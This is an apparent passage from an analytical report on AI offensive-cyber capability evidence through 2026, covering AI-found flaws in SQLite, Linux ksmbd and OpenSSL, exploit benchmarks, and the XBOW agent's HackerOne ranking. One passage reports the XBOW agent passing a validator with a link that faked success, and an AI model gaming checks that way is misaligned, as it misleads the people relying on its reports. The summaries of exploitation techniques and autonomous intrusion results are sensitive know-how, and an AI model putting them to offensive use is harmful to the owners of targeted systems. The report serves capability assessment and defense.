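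The official credit gives the AI a smaller role. CVE numbers identify publicly known vulnerabilities, and the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), an entry that Google supplied, lists the finder as Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep." This fits the account in The Hacker News better than Walker's wording does. The analysts worked out that a flaw existed, and the agent helped locate it in the code. If Google is right about the attackers, they had found the flaw before the analysts or the agent did.

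The rediscovered flaw was still a zero-day for SQLite's developers, and finding it may have helped users more than an ordinary discovery would, because it led to a fix for a flaw that somebody was about to exploit. But because somebody already knew about the flaw, it is weaker evidence that AI can find flaws nobody knows about. The 2024 find is better evidence of that, even though that flaw was so new that it had harmed no one.

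Outsiders can't check Google's account of the attackers because Google did not name them or publish the traces. The assessment that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to the CVE entry in April 2026 lists a proof of concept, the level below active exploitation. That is consistent with Google having stopped the attack in time, but also with the attack never having been imminent.

Coopersmith's *SQLite* (2025) reproduces Google's technical summary of the flaw, which is a counting mistake. When a query calculates totals or averages, SQLite numbers the columns that the query mentions. If there are more than 32,767, the number no longer fits in the space reserved for it and turns negative. SQLite then uses the negative number as a position in an array, so it reads and writes outside the array's memory.

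Google and SQLite's developers differ on how serious the flaw is. Google warns in its summary that an attacker could run code remotely and do significant damage. The CVE entry scores the flaw 7.2 out of 10, which is High rather than Critical, and rates the attack as complex. SQLite's developers mention only that an attacker who can already insert arbitrary SQL, the language of database queries, could cause a read past the end of an array. They say that few real applications give attackers that access, and that most published SQLite vulnerabilities give an attacker no new abilities. The developers have an obvious interest in playing down such reports, but their point about access is a good one. Attackers who were preparing to use the flaw presumably had some way to get that access.

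This flaw, unlike the first, had reached users. It affects SQLite releases before 3.50.2, and NIST's *CVE-2025-6965* lists two Siemens products and versions before 26 of Apple's operating systems for phones, computers, watches and televisions. SQLite dates its fix to 27 June 2025. Google's timeline puts the report on 28 June and the fix on 30 June, so at least one set of dates must be wrong, but the repair took a few days at most. Each company that builds SQLite into its products then had to send the fix to its own customers.

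### One hundred runs of o3 on the Linux kernel

Security researcher Sean Heelan came across a new Linux flaw while testing how well OpenAI's o3 could find an old one. His setup was much simpler than Big Sleep (Heelan, 2025, *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*). The model received code and instructions and wrote a report, with no debugger or other tools.

Heelan had been examining ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and had found a flaw in its login code by hand. The flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program frees a piece of memory and later uses it again, when something else may be stored there. To see whether o3 would find the same flaw, Heelan gave the model about 3,300 lines of code, a short explanation of ksmbd and an instruction to look for use-after-free flaws. Heelan also urged it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm.

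In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times. Heelan also counts 66 runs in which it reported no bug and 28 false alarms. The three figures add up to 102, so one of them must be slightly off. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never did.

A hit rate of 8 percent is useful because runs are easy to repeat. If each run has an independent 8 percent chance of a hit, ten runs give a 57 percent chance of at least one, and 28 runs give about 90 percent. Hits are difficult to recognise, however, because only about one in five of o3's flaw reports was correct.

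Heelan next gave o3 the code for all of ksmbd's commands, about 12,000 lines, and ran the test another 100 times. The model found the known flaw only once. But in the output of the other runs, Heelan noticed a report of a similar flaw in the code for logging out. The file-sharing protocol lets two connections share one session. If one of them logs out, ksmbd frees the memory that holds the user's details while the other connection may still be using it. Heelan had not known about this flaw, and reading the report showed that Heelan's proposed fix for the first one was inadequate for much the same reason.

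No one seems to have known of the logout flaw before, so it has a better claim to be a discovery than CVE-2025-6965. It is less clear how much credit o3 deserves, because Heelan chose the target and the type of flaw, selected the code, and picked out the true report from results with a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 1 to 50. A reader of the post objected that Heelan had really made the discovery, and that a flaw so similar to the benchmark was no surprise. The objection has some merit, since o3 was looking for a named type of mistake in code that had already produced one. Still, the instructions did not single out the logout code, and o3 worked out how the two connections could collide.

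Heelan replied that a model can be treated like a fuzzer, as a source of many guesses. With a good way to check them, it doesn't matter if 99 percent are nonsense. A crash quickly confirmed the SQLite flaw. A kernel flaw that depends on the timing of two connections is harder to confirm, and in this case an expert checked the model's reports by reading them.

According to o3's report, the flaw could let an attacker run code in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. Heelan called the flaw a remote zero-day but did not present an exploit. Ksmbd comes with Linux, but the flaw endangers only machines that use ksmbd to share files.

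### The AI Cyber Challenge final

In the August 2025 final of DARPA's contest, seven teams' systems searched for flaws for about 143 hours without human help. Their 53 tasks were based on real open-source projects, including the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers picked projects that matter to critical infrastructure and health care, and planted flaws in most of them. To get credit for a flaw, a system had to submit an input that reliably triggered it.

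DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, and that they also found 18 real flaws. In *SoK*, a later study that used the organisers' database, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them with a repair. They don't explain the difference, which may come from flaws the organisers confirmed after the announcement.

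Finding a planted flaw is rediscovery, but because the organisers know what they planted, they can count what the systems miss. The systems in the final missed 9 of 63 flaws, whereas no one can tell how many Big Sleep overlooked in SQLite or o3 overlooked in Linux. Most of the planted flaws were handmade variations on old ones, so that a model could not simply remember them from its training data. A few were real zero-days that the organisers had come across while preparing the contest.

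To see how hard the planted flaws were to find, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the parts of each program that contained them, for up to six hours at a time. It found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where the inputs often have to follow complicated formats. The teams' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed. Triggering some of these required a valid PDF or correctly compressed data, which random changes almost never produce but a language model can work out from the code.

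Fifteen of those 22 were in tasks that showed the systems a recent code change and asked what was wrong with it. Big Sleep had similar help in 2024. So several of the period's most impressive finds came from searches that someone had already narrowed down.

The final's results probably understate what the methods could do, because many of the failures were ordinary engineering problems. The second- and third-placed teams' systems stopped working partway through. Another system produced more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw and then crashed when it ran out of resources.

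DARPA gave the average cost as about $152 per task. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, this covers any successful submission, which could be an input that triggers a flaw, a repair, an assessment of someone else's bug report or a bundle of these, so it is not the cost of finding one flaw. The same slides put total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. Dividing that total by the 72 different flaws in DARPA's count, planted and real, gives about $5,000 per flaw. The total includes the cost of repairs and of seven teams searching the same code, so one good system might find flaws for much less.

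Little can be said about the severity of the 18 or 25 real flaws, which matter most for novelty, because the organisers withheld the details so that maintainers could fix them first. Some of the flaws had probably reached users, since the projects are widely used. In one case, the maintainers had independently found and fixed the flaw at about the same time.

### Fifteen flaws in OpenSSL

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts a large share of internet traffic, and experts have examined its code for years. In August 2025 the security company AISLE began searching it with an AI system. That September, OpenSSL (2025) published three of the flaws the system found, and in January OpenSSL (2026) published most of the next batch. AISLE says that its system found all 12 vulnerabilities fixed in the January release and that maintainers used its suggested repairs for five of them.

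AISLE chose the target, but OpenSSL's own developers confirmed the flaws and rated their severity, so these finds are easier to trust than a company's description of its own success. The developers rated one of the 15 flaws High, three Moderate and eleven Low. Many of the Low-rated flaws can only crash a program, and only under rare conditions.

The flaw rated High is nearly the same mistake as the one in Courier. Some encrypted messages carry a short value that the recipient needs to decrypt them, and OpenSSL copied it into a fixed-size block of memory without checking its length. It did this before checking whether the message was genuine, so an attacker would not need a valid key. The attacker could cause a crash or, depending on the machine's protections, run their own code on it. The flaw affected every release series from 3.0 to 3.6 that OpenSSL still supported, so it had reached users.

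Other flaws were far older. AISLE dates some to 1998, which means many people had looked at the code and missed them. The company also reports finding six flaws that the developers fixed before the faulty code was in any release.

It is less clear how much the AI did alone. In its advisories, OpenSSL credits AISLE's researchers with reporting the flaws, and the claim that an autonomous system found them comes from AISLE. In its account of the 12 flaws, AISLE does not say how many false alarms the system raised, what it cost to run or how much sorting its staff had to do. The kernel experiment achieved much less, but Heelan published its failures, so it is more informative on these points.

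AISLE reported one of the Moderate flaws on 11 September 2025, and Hamza, a researcher at Metadust, independently reported it on 14 October. AISLE missed part of the High flaw. In February 2026 OpenSSL updated its notice because Jan Lübbe of Pengutronix had shown that a second type of message was affected.

In *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, Fort describes another overlap, in the April 2026 release. AISLE had found five of the release's seven flaws, and Anthropic had independently found one of those five. If two companies looking for flaws to fix find the same one, an attacker with similar tools might find it too.

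### Novelty and the rate of discovery

If a trigger requires only that an AI system find a vulnerability the software's makers don't know about, AI had met that requirement by August 2024, at DARPA's semifinal. If the flaw must also look exploitable, AI had met the requirement by October 2024. The evidence no longer depends on any single company's claims, since OpenSSL's developers have confirmed AI-found flaws that their own reviewers missed for decades.

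None of these systems found a new kind of flaw. They found flaws such as unchecked lengths, numbers too large for the space allotted to them, and memory used after it was released, which are among the oldest mistakes in programming. This doesn't matter for triggers that require a zero-day, but it does for those that require a novel method or strategy, such as the second route to OpenAI's Critical level.

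Karnofsky's narrower tripwire is a dramatic acceleration in the discovery of high-value vulnerabilities or exploits. The most striking figures on speed come from OpenSSL. A post that Schneier quotes with approval in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* credits AISLE with 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that received a 2025 number. This share doesn't establish acceleration, because one keen searcher can find nearly all the flaws reported in a year without the total being unusual. To show acceleration, one would need to know how many flaws people would have found over the same period without AI. The duplicate report from Metadust suggests that they would have found at least some.

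It is harder to show that the flaws are of high value. Only one of AISLE's first 15 finds was rated High. In August 2025 Google reported Big Sleep's first batch of 20 flaws in open-source software. According to TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues*, the agent found and reproduced each flaw by itself, and a human expert reviewed them before Google reported them. But a long list of finds can include some very minor ones. It's FOSS describes one of Big Sleep's finds in the video software FFmpeg as a flaw in a decoder for the first 10 to 20 frames of a 1995 computer game.

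The pace continued after 2025. DARPA offered the finalists bonuses for using their systems on important open-source software, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026. That is several times the number of real flaws found in the final, but the teams had months instead of six days, and people worked with the maintainers on the results.

No one in the cases above ran Karnofsky's proposed test of how many more flaws experienced researchers find with a model's help. Heelan thought that o3 could make an expert significantly more efficient, but did not measure this. Zhang and colleagues did have a baseline, an ordinary fuzzer, and the 22 planted flaws it could not reach are the clearest evidence from 2025 that language models add something. But a fuzzer is a much weaker standard than a skilled person. Anthropic has since run successive models on the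 same thousand or so open-source projects and graded the worst crash that each model could produce. The results show how fast the models are improving, but they don't include the comparison with human researchers that the tripwire would require.

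## Turning a flaw into a working attack on a defended system

Google's team thought an attacker could probably exploit the first SQLite flaw, and Heelan presented no exploit for the one in Linux. But OpenAI's Critical level and Meta's Cyber 2 both require exploits that work against well-protected software. In 2024 and 2025, AI systems were much further from producing such exploits than one might expect from their record of finding flaws.

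### From a crash to control

Courier's overlong file name only crashes the program. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes exploitation as gradually gaining control from such a starting point. An attacker uses a small error, perhaps an overflow of a few bytes, to read or change memory that should be out of reach. With enough of that access, the attacker can make the program run instructions of their choosing.

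Modern systems obstruct each stage. Address randomisation puts a program's code and data in different places each time it starts, so the attacker doesn't know where they are. A canary is a secret value stored next to the address that an overflow would overwrite, and the program stops if that value changes. An attacker facing both protections often has to learn something about the program's memory first, which may take a second flaw.

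A sandbox limits what an attacker can do after a successful attack. Browsers run the code of web pages inside one, so an attacker who takes over that code still can't read the user's files. Full control of the computer may take one flaw to get into the browser, another to leave the sandbox and a third to take over the operating system. The full attack fails if the makers have fixed any of these flaws.

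The exploit also has to be reliable. If it works one time in ten, it may crash the target the other nine times, and the crashes can alert the owners. Reliability is especially hard to achieve in the Linux kernel, as Wang and colleagues explain, because many processes share its memory and many of its flaws depend on timing that an attacker can't fully control.

Flaws in web applications are often easier to exploit. A typical one is a missing permission check, which an attacker may be able to use with a single well-chosen request, and there are no memory protections to bypass. Most early research on AI and exploits used web flaws.

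### Flaws with and without a description

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (April 2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a browser, a command line and the public descriptions of 15 known flaws, most of them in web software. Given five tries at each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87 percent), while nine other models exploited none. GPT-4's success rate per try was 40 percent.

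When the researchers withheld the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws. It correctly identified five but failed to exploit four of them. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Two years later, Anthropic reported that its own model was better at finding flaws in the Firefox browser than at exploiting them. Both conclusions can be right, because a described web flaw may take a few requests to exploit, whereas a memory flaw in a browser can take weeks of expert work. GPT-4 could also search the web, and may have found instructions for exploiting some of the 15.

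In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) divided the work among several agents and got better results without describing the flaws to them. One GPT-4 agent explored a website and made a plan, a second assigned the jobs, and specialist agents each tried one kind of attack. The agents exploited 42 percent of 14 web flaws within five tries, and 18 percent of individual tries succeeded.

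The flaws were already public, and were zero-days only in the sense that the agents did not know about them. The researchers included only flaws they could exploit by hand, so each website had a usable weakness, which an attacker searching well-maintained software can't count on.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), a harder test, collected 40 web flaws with critical severity ratings. Each took between 5 and 24 hours of work to set up and reproduce. The best agents, running on GPT-4o, exploited up to 13 percent of the flaws without a description and 25 percent with one. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists lower results for the original test, 10 and 12.5 percent, and notes that a later audit found problems with how the test judged success. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent on 34 of the 40 tasks, still using the original version.

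*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the main 2025 test for memory flaws, measured whether an agent could trigger a known flaw, but did not cover exploitation. It used 1,507 flaws from 188 projects. The agent received the code and a description of a flaw, and had to produce an input that triggered it. GPT-5 did best, succeeding 22 percent of the time when it could reason at length before acting.

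Scores then rose quickly. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving all of CyberGym by late 2025. But a model passes a CyberGym task by causing a crash in a build that stops at the first memory error. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) object to tests that count a crash as exploitation, because they can't distinguish a model that crashes a program from one that takes it over.

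### OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 percent on capture-the-flag challenges and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent. This increase was the most widely reported result of the period.

In a capture-the-flag challenge, someone builds a small system with a deliberate weakness and hides a piece of text, the flag, behind it. Submitting the flag proves that the attacker broke in. OpenAI gave its models a Linux machine with common hacking tools and tested them on public, professional-level challenges that each take at least two steps to exploit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the company ran each challenge 16 times and measured pass@12, which credits a model with a challenge if it succeeds at least once in 12 tries.

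Unreliable models can score high on this measure. A model with an independent 10 percent chance of success on every try at every challenge would score 72 percent on average. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score of 76 percent therefore doesn't mean that it could reliably solve three in four challenges.

Much of the improvement probably came from the model's ability to work on a task for longer. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first OpenAI model trained to continue a task after filling its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and OpenAI credits this for the better results on long challenges. The outside testing company Irregular, which had little time to experiment with the feature, found no improvement over GPT-5. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 17, 11 and 1.

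A defended network differs from these exercises in ways that matter for the triggers. The designer of a challenge guarantees that it has a solution, finding the flag confirms success, and failed attempts carry no penalty. A hardened network may have no way in, and monitoring software is designed to detect hundreds of failed attempts. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that any defended environment would catch these long brute-force attacks "pretty easily."

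OpenAI also used cyber ranges, which are emulated networks where a model has to break into several machines in sequence. It reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, given 16 tries at each of eight scenarios, passed six, partly completed one and failed one. The failed scenario required the model to work through an unstable connection to an intermediate machine and then gain higher privileges on the target.

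These ranges are closer to a real intrusion, but OpenAI acknowledged that they had no defenders or monitoring that could interrupt the model. They also had less of the clutter that builds up on a network people use. The company said that even excellent results on all its cyber tests would not be enough to place a model at High. It judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below that level, and in December it judged its next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below it too.

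### The change in 2026

Firefox is the best case for comparing how well AI finds flaws and how well it exploits them, because Anthropic tested both on the same flaws. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them high-severity. Ben Asher and colleagues then asked the model to exploit the flaws it had found. It succeeded twice in several hundred tries, which cost about $4,000. Both exploits worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox.

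Ben Asher and colleagues put the cost of finding a flaw at roughly a tenth of the cost of exploiting one. They thought this gave defenders an advantage, but that it was unlikely to last long. A month later, Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected organisations. The model produced working exploits in 181 runs, many of which must have used the same flaws.

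Two academic tests followed in May. For ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues assembled 898 known flaws from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, an agent received an input that triggered it and had two hours to turn that input into an exploit that ran unauthorised code. The researchers first ran the tasks with standard protections such as address randomisation switched off, then switched them on and retested each model on the tasks it had solved.

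| Model | Exploits with protections off | Exploits that still succeeded with protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |

In one case, GPT-5.4 started from a V8 flaw that caused a crash only in a version meant for developers. It found a way to trigger the flaw in the normal version and eventually used it to run its own code. It could no longer run that code once the protections were restored.

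Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit. The researchers estimated privately that 60 to 70 percent would allow code execution with the protections off, so Mythos Preview exploited about 25 to 29 percent of those. It also broke into another 69 targets using a different flaw from the one supplied, but these did not count towards its score. Sometimes agents found a better flaw near the supplied one, though they may also have remembered published flaws in old versions of the software.

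ExploitBench is narrower, covering 41 flaws in V8, but it leaves all of V8's protections on. Lee and Brumley divide exploitation into 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code, and a program checks each one. The public models routinely reached the faulty code and often caused crashes, but V8's sandbox stopped nearly all of them. GPT-5.5 ran arbitrary code through only one flaw, and only with OpenAI's agent software. Mythos Preview did so through 18 of the 41.

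Even those 18 fall short of taking over a computer. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares the result to controlling one browser tab. The agents also received the patch, which showed them where the mistake was. Still, some of the work was exceptional. Public exploits for one flaw worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that almost always worked. Lee had discussed the same approach with someone who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

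Anthropic's researchers wrote that account of their own company's model, but an outside review supports their findings on exploitation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

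Epoch AI found it harder to establish that discovery had improved. High and critical vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. The rise coincided with the arrival of Mythos Preview, but also with Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in credits for using it. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, which people and other AI tools had already searched thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

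According to the review, progress in exploitation has the practical benefit of reducing false alarms. A model that can write an exploit can use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real, which means less work for the people who have to read the reports.

Models also got better at carrying out whole intrusions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step takeover of a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 a few weeks later. The network had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended system.

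OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that the company's Astra model got a perfect score on ExploitBench. Because Astra might have seen the flaws ExploitBench tests during training, OpenAI also tried it on 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. In the process, Astra discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit.

Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it combined previously unknown flaws into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, less than ten months after judging GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High.

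### How far the 2025 systems were from Critical and Cyber 2

The tests run in 2025 showed nothing close to the zero-day exploits for many hardened systems that the first route to Critical requires, and later tests make it unlikely that the earlier ones missed the ability. None of the successful ExploitGym attacks by Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, worked against standard protections. On ExploitBench, Cheng and colleagues found that no model before Opus 4.6 got further than triggering the flaw. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, also in February 2026. It did so as a precaution, because it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached even that level.

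Most of the 2025 tests were far easier than the threshold, so failures are more informative than passes, as Karnofsky argued about such tests. The 76 percent score could justify harder tests, but it could not show that a model was near Critical.

A model can also fail because the testers didn't get the best out of it. Irregular made little use of the feature that had raised OpenAI's own scores, and ExploitGym gave each model one attempt per flaw and no specialised tools. A skilled team with a larger budget would probably have got better results from the same models. But the models would have needed to do far better to succeed against many hardened systems with no person involved.

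The evidence on the second route, a novel attack strategy carried out from start to finish against hardened targets, is more indirect. OpenAI's and the AI Security Institute's ranges had no defenders, and in April 2026 the institute was still planning ranges with active monitoring. No model before Mythos Preview had finished the institute's undefended 32-step network, so it would be surprising if an earlier model could have invented and completed a new kind of attack on a hardened network.

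Meta's Cyber 2 was closer to being met in one respect, because the OpenSSL flaws show that AI systems could find serious zero-days in popular, well-protected software by 2025. It is unknown whether any of these flaws would have taken a team of experts the month that Meta specifies, since a flaw can survive for decades because nobody looks in the right place. Cyber 2 also requires reliable, automated exploitation, which was much further off. In the early web tests, success rates were 40 percent or less per try, even though those flaws were easier to exploit than the ones Meta describes.

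Cyber 2 also requires the AI to exploit the flaw before defenders can find and patch it, and none of the 2025 tests measured such a race. Anthropic later timed part of one. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Mythos Preview took 31 minutes to produce its first proof-of-concept exploit for a Windows kernel flaw. It was working from a published patch, so only people who had not installed the update were still at risk.

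## What first place in a bug-bounty ranking shows

Most tests of AI hacking in 2025 used exercises built to be solvable. XBOW, a start-up, wanted to test its hacking agent, also called XBOW, on live websites whose owners would judge the results. It entered the agent on HackerOne, where companies invite outsiders to look for flaws, and announced in June 2025 that the agent led the platform's US ranking. In *Taking the Top Hacker in the US to New Heights*, XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor (2025), wrote that the company's AI "now rivals and surpasses top-tier human hackers."

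In *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins confirmed the first-place ranking, "measured by reputation". How much the ranking supports de Moor's claim depends on what earns reputation.

### How hackers earn points

In a bug bounty, a company lists the websites and programs that outsiders may test and pays for the flaws they report. The average payment on HackerOne was $1,090 in the year to June 2025, according to its *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025). Other organisations run vulnerability disclosure programmes, which take reports but don't pay for them.

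Under the current scoring rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, a hacker starts with 100 points and gains 7 for each report that the programme accepts as real. A duplicate of someone else's report earns at most 2 points, and a report marked "informative", which the programme won't act on, earns none. A hacker loses 5 points for a report marked "not applicable", unless they withdraw it first.

A bounty adds another 10 to 50 points, depending on how it compares with the same programme's usual payments. Suppose one programme pays $300 on average, with a standard deviation of $100, and another pays $5,000 with a standard deviation of $3,000. A $400 bounty from the first adds 50 points, while a $4,000 bounty from the second adds only 15. The points therefore don't reflect how hard a programme's systems are to break, and a hacker can score higher by choosing easier programmes.

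Having many reports accepted also helps. Nine accepted reports without a bounty earn 63 points, more than the 57 for one accepted report with the largest bonus. Unpaid programmes count towards the combined ranking, except for a type called Essential, which awards no points.

HackerOne's *Leaderboards* explains that the country rankings go by reputation gained over a chosen period and include only hackers who have opted in. HackerOne has long known that reputation can reward quantity over quality, and its *Expanding Reputation* introduced two averages to correct for this, Signal (average reputation per report) and Impact (average reputation per bounty). HackerOne's *90-Day Leaderboard* describes a separate ranking that multiplies a hacker's reputation by their percentile on both averages. XBOW placed first in the ranking by reputation alone.

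### How XBOW finds and checks flaws

HackerOne lists hundreds of thousands of possible targets, so XBOW first had to choose among them. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* explains that language models and staff compiled the programmes' rules into a database. One programme still removed XBOW because its rules banned automatic scanners. Software then scored the sites on signals such as login forms, firewalls and the technology they ran on. It also grouped near-identical sites by comparing their text and screenshots, since a flaw in one copy probably exists in the others.

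A person gives the agent a web address and perhaps a password, and the agent then explores and attacks the site without further direction. In an earlier search of open-source web applications, XBOW attacked each application 100 times for each of four kinds of flaw.

So many attempts would normally produce a lot of false alarms. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt (2025) explained why in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk about his work at XBOW. He gave the example of a medical test that is 99 percent accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Among 10,000 people, the test will probably flag the one who is ill, along with about 100 who are not. Software flaws are also rare, so even a model that is usually right about them raises mostly false alarms.

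Heelan had to read o3's reports on the Linux kernel to sort them. XBOW automates much of this work with validators, programs that require the agent to prove its claims. If the agent reports that it can insert commands into a site's database, it has to supply two web requests, one that makes the database wait one second and one that makes it wait five. Ordinary code then sends both requests and times the responses. For cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, the validator opens the agent's link in a browser and checks whether a message pops up on the right site.

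The agent sometimes got past a validator without finding a real flaw. One early validator did not check what kind of link it had received, so the agent submitted a link that produced the message by itself. Such mistakes can be fixed, but some flaws are hard to check by program. They include errors in business logic, where every part of a site works as written but a user can still do something the owner never intended, like seeing another customer's orders. Relying on validators therefore steers XBOW towards flaws that are simple to prove.

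### What became of about 1,060 reports

XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports by the time of its announcement. The outcomes it lists add up to 1,044, and it doesn't account for the rest.

| Outcome by June 2025 | Reports | Share of 1,044 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and resolved | 130 | 12% |
| Accepted, not resolved | 303 | 29% |
| New | 33 | 3% |
| Awaiting review | 125 | 12% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 20% |
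| Informative | 209 | 20% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3% |

Programmes had therefore accepted 433 reports, which is 41 percent of all the reports in the list and 49 percent of the 886 that had received a decision. Duplicates are usually real flaws that another hacker reported first, and adding them brings the second share to 72 percent. XBOW says many of the "informative" reports went to programmes whose rules excluded that kind of flaw or flaws in other companies' products. Even so, its figures don't fit its statement that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real, actionable issue.

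How quickly a flaw is repaired depends on the software's owners, so the small number of resolved reports counts less against XBOW than it might seem to. HackerOne (2026) says the average time to resolve a report fell from 135 days to 62 in two years. According to XBOW, most of the 303 accepted but unresolved flaws came from disclosure programmes, which acknowledged them but took no further action.

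XBOW also gives severity ratings for the 885 of its 1,060 reports that date from the previous 90 days: 54 critical (6 percent), 242 high (27 percent), 524 medium (59 percent) and 65 low (7 percent). Programmes had accepted only 433 reports in total, so at least 452 of the 885 had not been accepted, and the 54 rated critical may include unconfirmed flaws.

Other sources give slightly different figures. TechRepublic's *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne's Leaderboard* (2025) lists 132 resolved reports, perhaps because XBOW updated its post. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* credits the agent with 285 vulnerabilities but doesn't explain which ones it counts.

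The best outside check is HackerOne's (2025) statement that autonomous agents submitted more than 560 valid reports in its reporting year, which ended six days after XBOW's announcement. XBOW's 433 accepted reports fit within that total, which covers six agents, according to Expert Insights' *HackerOne*. HackerOne also found that 49 percent of the agents' reports were valid, the same share as among XBOW's decided reports. If that rate covers every submission, the six agents sent about 1,140 reports, and nearly all of them were XBOW's.

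### From the rank to an expert's skill

De Moor's conclusion needs four premises:

1. Reputation measures the ability to find real flaws.
2. The agent earned the points, not the people who run it.
3. The hackers it overtook were experts competing on similar terms.
4. Skill at the flaws it found carries over to the rest of an expert's work.

Reputation measures ability to some extent, because companies judge the reports and gain nothing by flattering XBOW. But the choice of programme strongly affects the results. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced on the site frontpage, one reader counted 22 valid reports of 24 closed at Walt Disney and 3 of 43 at AT&T. Others pointed out that Disney pays no bounties, and that AT&T's programme is narrower and excludes more kinds of flaw.

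Prins said that AI tools "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, he gives XBOW a score of around 17 and says it reflects flaws of low to medium severity. This score must be XBOW's Impact, which runs from 0 to 50. The article calls it a reputation score, but hackers start with 100 reputation points. An ordinary bounty adds 15 points, so XBOW's bounties were worth only a little more than ordinary ones.

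XBOW looks better on severity ratings than on Impact. A third of its ratings were critical or high, compared with about 28 percent of all valid reports on HackerOne that year (23,700 of 84,900). Both measures can be accurate, because Impact covers only paid bounties, while the ratings also cover unpaid programmes and reports that nobody had accepted. The flaws XBOW found were probably no more trivial than the average hacker's. An expert should do better than average, though, and XBOW's own early reports tended to be more severe. Prins, in *Welcome, Hackbots*, quotes the company as saying that 65 reports since September, 20 of them critical, had taken it to 11th place in the US. Reaching that rank with so few reports also suggests that the US ranking is less crowded near the top than it sounds.

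People were involved before and after each attack. HackerOne's early-2025 rules for AI agents prohibit fully autonomous operation and require human experts to investigate and confirm every finding before submission. XBOW says that its findings were fully automated and that its security team reviewed them only to comply with this rule. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, argues that anyone with a veto is part of the system, and calls the result "humans + AI together". He develops a rival tool, but his description of the process matches XBOW's own.

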